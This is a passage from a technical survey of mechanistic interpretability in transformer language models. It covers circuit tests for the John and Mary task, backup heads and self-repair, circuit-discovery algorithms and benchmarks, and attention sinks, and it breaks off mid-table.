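Finding the heads one path at a time doesn't show that the list is right as a whole, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference after replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name prompts.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. The gap was 0.46 on a normal logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance, though later retests found that this figure depends heavily on the ablation method. Faithfulness is also an easy test to pass, since a cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1.

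Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one. Either copy alone is faithful, but removing it leaves the model working and the circuit broken. A complete circuit should therefore respond to damage in the same way as the model does:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every subset } K \text{ of } C .$$

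Twenty-six heads have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried a sample. The gap stayed small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they built $K$ one head at a time, each time adding the head that widened the gap most, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole logit difference. The circuit therefore fails this test. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could tell from them what was missing.

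Minimality asks whether every part is needed. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The heads in $K$ are removed first because removing a head has little effect while another can substitute for it. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the normal value, but that is a low threshold, and two of the backup heads only just exceeded it.

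Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by discarding a repeated name, repeating Mary should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Repeating John instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

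### Heads that push against the answer

Head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name in the John and Mary sentence, but it is useful on average. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does, and 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the John and Mary sentence, the head suppresses a copied name in the same way, but that name happens to be correct.

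The negative heads' behaviour depends on the name movers. Once the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream, the negative heads attend more to Mary and lower its logit. If the name movers are removed, the negative heads suppress the name less.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all three name movers at once to check for missing copies. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing Mary's name. They labelled eight of these as backups, though the number depended on an arbitrary cut-off.

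McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way from negative heads. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more. Both kinds of head partly compensate for the removal. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads, and most of the rest came from heads that began to copy the name.

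In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with similar results. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. They then tried to find the backups without knowing which heads they were. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that damage grows once the name movers are gone scored 0.94.

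"Backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is no switch. Instead of deleting a component, they vary the strength $\lambda$ of the signal it carries, from its normal value (1) through no signal (0) to the value from the opposite prompt (−1). They then measure how much a later unit $r$ contributes to the right answer, and find that it follows a straight line,

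$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit helps more as the signal weakens, with no threshold at which it starts. Of the ten heads the researchers could reach in the John and Mary circuit, seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. So did 52 of 81 units in four larger models judging whether statements are true. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted two further strengths to within 9 per cent of a typical unit's range. This is good evidence that the units that fit don't switch on at a threshold, though it comes mostly from one task. The backups also contributed 0.57 in the intact model, which fits badly with the idea that they are idle.

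### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the right token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

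Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which might encourage spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, Google DeepMind's seven-billion-weight Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the compensation.

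Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation involves no other head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2 per cent, the logit rises by 0.3 even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct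 effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation made the remaining contributions grow on every token they checked, while resampling did so on 91 per cent of tokens. This is another reason to be wary of zero ablation.

Newer measurements also show several sources of repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL after zeroing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51 of this, and rescaling and weaker copy suppression supplied the rest. The paper also found repair in another model when it stored some heads' weights at low precision, so repair can occur without deleting anything.

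### When removing a head changes nothing

Because of self-repair, a head can play a role in the intact model even if removing it causes no drop in performance, so the common inference from "no drop" to "no role" is unreliable. The name movers write the answer in the intact model, yet removing all three causes a drop of only 5 per cent. McGrath and colleagues go further and suggest that a model is more likely to withstand the ablation of its more important components.

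Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery because it only requires deciding whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter so much more than the others that they stay near the top even when greatly underestimated. They also expect some drop to remain, since repair is usually partial on ordinary text. This is reasonable for the strongest heads, but borderline heads could easily be missed, as could heads in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete. The John and Mary task is one such task, and most circuit studies use narrow tasks.

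If removing a head doesn't hurt performance, that is stronger evidence that the head is unimportant when its direct effect is also small and when removing it together with likely substitutes still has no effect. Another check is to freeze the later heads at their original outputs so that they can't compensate. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Even a head that looks unimportant on all these checks may matter in other text. Rushing and Nanda found the backup heads copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so these heads' small role in this task comes partly from the choice of sentences.

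The choice of model also matters. The four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested have seven to nine billion weights, roughly 60 to 75 times as many as GPT-2 small, and even these are small by current standards. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that few heads affect the logits directly, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report a more basic difference. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, and it undoes more when that layer writes more. This happens without any ablation. They did not find it in GPT-2 or the one other family.

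## How do algorithms search for the few edges that matter?

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit can include or exclude each one, so the number of possible circuits has almost 10,000 digits. There are about 528 million pairs of edges alone. Wang and colleagues narrowed the search by choosing which paths to test next at each step, which takes expertise and a lot of time. An algorithm needs a mechanical shortcut, and every shortcut in use can miss edges that matter.

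### Cutting one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, is the algorithm Conmy and colleagues used to find the 68 edges for completing year ranges. It mechanizes the backward search that researchers had been doing by hand:

1. Start with the complete graph and go to the final output.
2. Pick one edge that enters this component, and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
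3. Run the model. If its predictions barely move, cut the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the other edges that enter the component, then move on to the next component towards the input.

For step 3, the researcher sets a threshold $\tau$. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of it so far, ACDC cuts edge $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

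$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

An earlier study had traced the year-range circuit by hand. All 68 edges that ACDC found were also in the study's circuit, and they covered all five of the study's component types. So ACDC added nothing spurious here, although this doesn't show that it kept every edge that matters.

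ACDC tests each edge with all the earlier cuts in place. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer, ACDC cuts the first one it tests and keeps the second, whereas ablating each edge separately would miss both. Which edge it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order changed their results.

The replacement value matters here too. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did badly when it used replacement values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it used zeros.

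The main drawback is computing time, because every test requires another run of the model. On 200 John and Mary prompts, ACDC took more than five hours on one high-end graphics processor.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the results of the separate runs instead of performing them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

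Take an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum that includes $u$'s output, which is $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. Patching the edge therefore shifts $v$'s input by $z'_u - z_u$. The gradient at $v$'s input gives the rate at which the logit difference responds to a small shift in each direction. If that rate stayed constant over the whole shift, the effect of patching would be

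$$\Delta \text{LD} \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial\, \text{input}_v} .$$

For example, a shift of (0.5, −0.2) and a gradient of (2, 1) give an estimated change of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

Running the model once on each prompt gives the outputs of all components, and one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient at every input. Simple arithmetic then gives the 32,491 edge scores. To build a circuit, Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top ones.

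The estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching on a task where a small model continues the documentation of a Python function. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. EAP still matched hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A search only needs scores that separate the important edges from the rest, which is easier than estimating each effect accurately. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what is left.

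### When the gradient is flat

EAP measures the gradient only at the clean prompt, so it can give an essential edge a score of zero. Suppose an edge carries a single number $z$, and the logit difference is $2z$ until $z$ reaches 2, then stays at 4. If $z$ is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, a change of −4. But the gradient at $z = 4$ is 0, so EAP's estimate is (0 − 4) × 0 = 0.

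Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their version is called EAP-IG:

$$\Delta \text{LD} \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial\, \text{input}_v} \right|_{\text{a fraction } k/m \text{ of the way from corrupted to clean}}$$

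With $m = 5$, the points in the example are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 2 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −4 × 0.8 = −3.2. More points would bring it closer to the true −4, but Hanna and colleagues found that five were enough in practice. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the rest of the model on the result, so the example describes it exactly only if $z$ changes in proportion to the blend. A variant blends the activations inside the model instead, one layer at a time, which takes longer in deeper models.

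The averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Every gradient is zero there, so EAP would score all edges as irrelevant.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap was largest where EAP missed an essential edge. For prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next verb should be plural, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low. Little else in the circuit works without that edge. Many of the heads EAP selected also had no incoming edges, and removing these dead ends left nothing of its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

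EAP-IG also makes errors. On the John and Mary task, circuits found with EAP or EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found with real patching scores soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer in size to the true effects than EAP's, but they correlated more strongly with the true effects (above 0.8 on every task) and were better at picking out roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

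### Learning which edges to keep

All the gradient scores treat edges separately, and the effect of removing two edges together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. An alternative is to let all the edges compete at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge from $j$ to $i$ a mask $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, so that component $i$ reads

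$$\text{input}_i = \sum_{j} \left( m_{ji}\, z_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, z'_j \right).$$

A mask of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, 0 patches it completely, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep the predictions close to the original model's while a penalty pushes more and more masks to 0. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues also use learned masks to extract circuits from their weight-sparse models.

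Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory. Each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of the shared residual stream, so the program has to store each of those outputs separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on John and Mary sentences built from 30 templates, with all circuits reduced to about 3.4 per cent of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
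|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, and the differences were much smaller on sentences from a single template.

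Edge Pruning also found small circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt explained the task in words, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25 per cent right, against 82 per cent for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25 per cent right, against 89.25 per cent for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and those edges alone scored 72.5 per cent when the prompt explained the task in words, so the model seems to use much of the same circuitry for both kinds of prompt.

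Accuracy overstates how closely these circuits match the model. The first circuit agreed with the full model only 90 per cent of the time, on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would agree about half the time. Finding the circuits took 32 high-end processors, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of one circuit. They also warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

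### Heads that help and heads that hinder

A mask near 1 could mean that the part is essential, or only that nothing pushed the mask down. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) separate the two cases by fitting the masks more than once. Each head gets one mask, called a gate, that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. They first adjust the gates to make the correct answers more likely. Starting from those values, they fit the gates twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0.

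| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

An irrelevant head's gate doesn't affect the answers, so the push alone determines its value. The method fits only one number per head, which takes minutes even in a model with billions of weights. It also needs no corrupted prompts, so it works on tasks such as mathematics problems, where matched pairs are hard to write.

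Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights. On questions about grammar and common sense, over 60 per cent of heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating. On mathematics, 53 per cent were facilitating. To check the labels, they switched off heads in order of score. Removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

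The labels are much less stable than they appear from those averages. Across ten fits from different random starting points, 84 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. On grammar, at most 1.5 per cent of the heads in any model were facilitating in every fit, while on mathematics the share was 18 to 38 per cent. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This is consistent with the ablation results on backup heads. It also means a single fit finds one set of heads that works but can't show that the others are idle.

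Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from the labels. The gates shrink a head's output towards zero, so they share the weaknesses of zero ablation. The gates are also fitted to produce correct answers rather than to match the original model, so the gated model may outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

### What the common benchmark measures

Most of these papers tested their methods on different tasks with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four models and four kinds of task: John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. They score a circuit $C$ by the share of the full model's logit difference $m$ that it recovers:

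$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge patched. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges up to the whole model. Plotting $f$ against size gives a curve, from which the benchmark takes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and lower is better, because a circuit that overshoots the model differs from it as much as one that falls short.

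This table has CMD scores for four combinations of task and model. The last column shows how well a method's scores separate the true edges from the rest in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Object colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
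|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

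EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but plain EAP beat it on the hard science questions. A better approximation therefore doesn't always give a better circuit. Selecting whole components works badly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, which uses up the edge budget.

Real patching measures exactly what the gradient methods estimate, yet it did far worse than they did in Qwen. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that it tests each edge alone, so even exact scores may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. The learned masks consider edges together, but they weren't the best method either. The version in the table, from Li and Janson, also needs too much memory for the larger models.

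CMD is a weak test of how well a method finds the small circuits that researchers hope to read. It gives every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so half of the score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. Recovering nothing at any size below 1 per cent would add only about 0.01 to a method's score. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is 325 edges, several times as many as ACDC kept for the year ranges. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 near the top of the table therefore can't show which method finds the best small circuit.

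In 2025, a shared task invited other researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. The method with the highest CPR averaged the scores of three gradient methods with those of an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. It reached 2.43 on John and Mary in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the model does, typically because they leave out parts that work against the right answer. CPR is therefore useful for finding what helps the model, but a high value does not show that a circuit behaves like the model. A different team did best on CMD, and Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. They did not measure running time.

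*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the most recent result on this benchmark, from testing a method called RelP on Llama 3.1. RelP changes the backward pass by blocking gradients through some operations and passing them unaltered through others. It had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison used the scores from the original benchmark paper, so how RelP ranks against the shared-task entries is still unknown.

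*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for a different reason. If a method correctly identifies edges that work against the answer, it gives them large scores and includes them in its small circuits, which lowers $f$ and worsens its CMD. But a circuit with too many of these edges behaves differently from the model, so a worse score seems fair. The problem may be how the method turns its scores into a circuit.

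### From scores to a connected circuit

Edges with high scores don't necessarily form a connected circuit. An edge contributes nothing if no clean information reaches its starting point or if nothing leads from its end to the output. Hanna and colleagues handle this with a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They then remove any dead ends.

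A greedy search can commit too early. Suppose there are two routes from input to output, each with two edges, and the search can keep only two edges. Counting back from the output, the edges of the first route score 5 and 1, and those of the second score 4 and 4. The search takes the edge that scores 5 first. It can then keep only one more edge, so it can't complete the second route, even though that route has the higher total (8 versus 6).

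Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the team that did best on CMD, replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. If $x_e$ is 1 for a chosen edge and 0 otherwise, and $a_e$ is the edge's score, the program solves

$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k .$$

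Both ends of a chosen edge must also be in the circuit, and every component in the circuit except the input and the output must have at least one edge in and one edge out. The solver finds the set of $k$ edges with the highest total under these rules.

Nikankin and colleagues made two other changes. The first is to discard edges whose score is positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. In GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, 9.1 per cent of edges changed sign across ten samples. The second is to reserve a fixed share of the budget for edges that help the answer, so that edges that work against it don't take their places.

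The gains were small. With the integer program and a reserved share, CMD improved in four of six cases and got worse in the other two. In GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, for instance, it improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The best share differs between tasks, and the solver becomes too slow for large models. In early experiments, the integer program reached much higher total scores than the greedy search, but its circuits weren't much more faithful. So for now, inaccurate edge scores seem to limit faithfulness more than the selection method does.

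### Comparing methods on small circuits

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared methods by how many edges each one needs to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, which is more informative about small circuits. Faithfulness here means how much closer the circuit's predictions are to the model's, in KL divergence, than those of the empty circuit. All the tests used GPT-2 small.

| Task | ACDC: edges (model runs) | EAP-IG with greedy search: edges | Learned policy: edges |
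|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Year ranges | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 |
| "He" or "she" | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 |
| Singular or plural verb | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (best 0.72) | Not reached with 3,000 | 650 (reaching 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison. EAP-IG came close on some tasks with a tiny fraction of the compute, but on others it needed at least ten times as many edges. Methods with similar CMD scores can therefore leave researchers with circuits of very different sizes to interpret.

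ACDC does far better in Khadka's tests than in those by Bhaskar and colleagues. One likely reason is that Khadka used only 20 prompt pairs per task, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues used 30 sentence templates and scored the circuits on separate prompts. A circuit that only has to work on a narrow set of sentences can be smaller. Khadka didn't test Edge Pruning.

The learned policy in the last column is Khadka's contribution. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all start afresh on each task, so Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to search for circuits. It starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can cut a batch of edges, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and penalized if faithfulness falls below a target.

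Khadka trained it on twelve variants of three tasks and then tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, it found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.83 on the new tasks. Where earlier studies existed, these circuits contained most or all of the components those studies had identified. This shows that some skill at pruning carries over between tasks, but it doesn't yet save any computation. The initial training took about 600,000 runs of the model. The last four rows of the table show results after a short period of extra training on each new task, which took about 40,000 more runs per task, more than ACDC needs to search from scratch.

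### One library for many methods

In July 2026, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues released CircuitKIT (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*), a library that runs thirteen search algorithms and stores their results in the same format. This makes it easier to search for a circuit with one method and check it against another that makes different assumptions. Seth and colleagues tested six of the algorithms, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, on four families of models, and recommend EAP-IG as the default. The other seven, including RelP, have so far been tested only on GPT-2 with the John and Mary task.

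CircuitKIT can also turn a user's own examples into matched prompt pairs, for instance by replacing a person's name or a place with another. EAP and EAP-IG subtract the two prompts' activations position by position, so by default the library discards pairs whose tokens don't line up. It also warns about pairs with the same answer, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, because they contain no difference for the search to trace.

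Two of the six better-tested algorithms need only clean prompts, which helps users who have no suitable pairs. IBCircuit learns a mask that keeps the model able to do the task while letting through as little information as possible. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model without using gradients. Neither algorithm appears in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark results or in Khadka's comparison.

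## Why can a head attend strongly to a token that hardly matters?

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, while searching for a circuit takes extra runs or at least a gradient. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the weights are a fair guide to how strongly each head writes a name. In other heads they can be badly misleading, because what a token adds to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight.

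### A weight is one factor of three

Two tokens with the same attention weight add different amounts to a head's output if one has a longer projected value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone credit Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with an early correction, multiplying the weight by the length of the projected value.

Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to a name. The first token's projected value has length 0.02, and the name's has length 4. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, while the name adds one of length 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. The name's vector is about eleven times as long, even though the first token's attention weight is eighteen times as large.

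Length is still not enough, because vectors can reinforce or cancel one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define the contribution weight of token $j$ as

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j) .$$

The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to that of the head's output, and the alignment between the projected value and the output. Alignment is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Like attention weights, the contributions of all tokens add up to 1, but a single contribution can be negative or greater than 1.

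This calculation leaves out the remaining 0.05 of attention in the example. If the vectors for the name and the first token point the same way, the output has length 0.218, with shares of 0.92 from the name and 0.08 from the first token. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.182, and the shares are 1.10 and −0.10.

The formula also works for a whole attention layer if $o_i$ is the sum of all its heads' outputs. A head that writes very little then contributes very little to the result, even though its attention weights add up to 1, as they do in every head.

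In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in tokens' contributions each factor explains. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45 per cent, and the weight multiplied by alignment 83 per cent. For the first token, the weight explained only 8 per cent, while length multiplied by alignment explained 73 per cent. A researcher can therefore infer almost nothing about the first token's contribution from how much attention it receives.

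### Attention sinks

The first token is a special case because it is usually an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and cites a finding that the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of the heads in Llama and similar models. Sinks also occur at punctuation and separator tokens, and on patches of plain background in vision models.

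The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no token in the sentence is relevant to the head. For example, a head that attends to repeated names must still put its attention somewhere in a sentence without any. If nearly all of it goes to a token with a tiny projected value, the head adds little to the residual stream.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that the value has to be tiny if the head is to write almost nothing. Say the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens together add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, which is all that can cancel the sink's own contribution. Hence

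$$\|\tilde v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon} .$$

If a head puts 95 per cent of its attention on the sink, its longest value vector has length 1, and its output has length at most 0.01, then the sink's value vector can have length at most 0.063.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on random vectors to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest. In every run, the head developed a sink with a value close to zero, although it could also have produced the zeros by combining several values that cancel out.

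If heads use sinks because they can't switch themselves off, giving them an off switch should make such sinks unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer (which processes image patches instead of words) with a gate that can shrink each head's output. Sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to none, which is good evidence for the softmax explanation. But sinks with values of ordinary size rose from 0.09 per image to 3.80, so the gate apparently encouraged heads to concentrate attention on a single token for some other reason.

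Measurements in trained language models show that sinks have short values. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the first token's value with that of a typical value in the same head, across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 63 per cent of the attention in a Llama model with one billion weights, but supplied 24 per cent of the attention layers' output. They report 71 and 14 per cent for the eight-billion-weight version, but those figures are less certain because the paper lists the same ones for a three-billion-weight model.

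### The same pattern in Gemma-4

A sink's high attention weight doesn't show that its value is small. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models convert an image into a few thousand tokens and place the question after them. Zhang and colleagues call an image token a visual sink if it gets at least 100 times the average attention for image tokens and lies outside the object the question asks about.

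For each of the seven models with strong visual sinks, the researchers took the layer where the sinks were strongest and measured the length of the vector that the sinks add, relative to the head's full output. They did the same for the text sink, the text token that gets the most attention from the question.

| Model | Visual sinks' share of attention on the image | Visual sinks' vector, relative to the output | Text sink's vector, relative to the output | Alignment of the output with and without visual sinks |
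|---|---|---|---|---|
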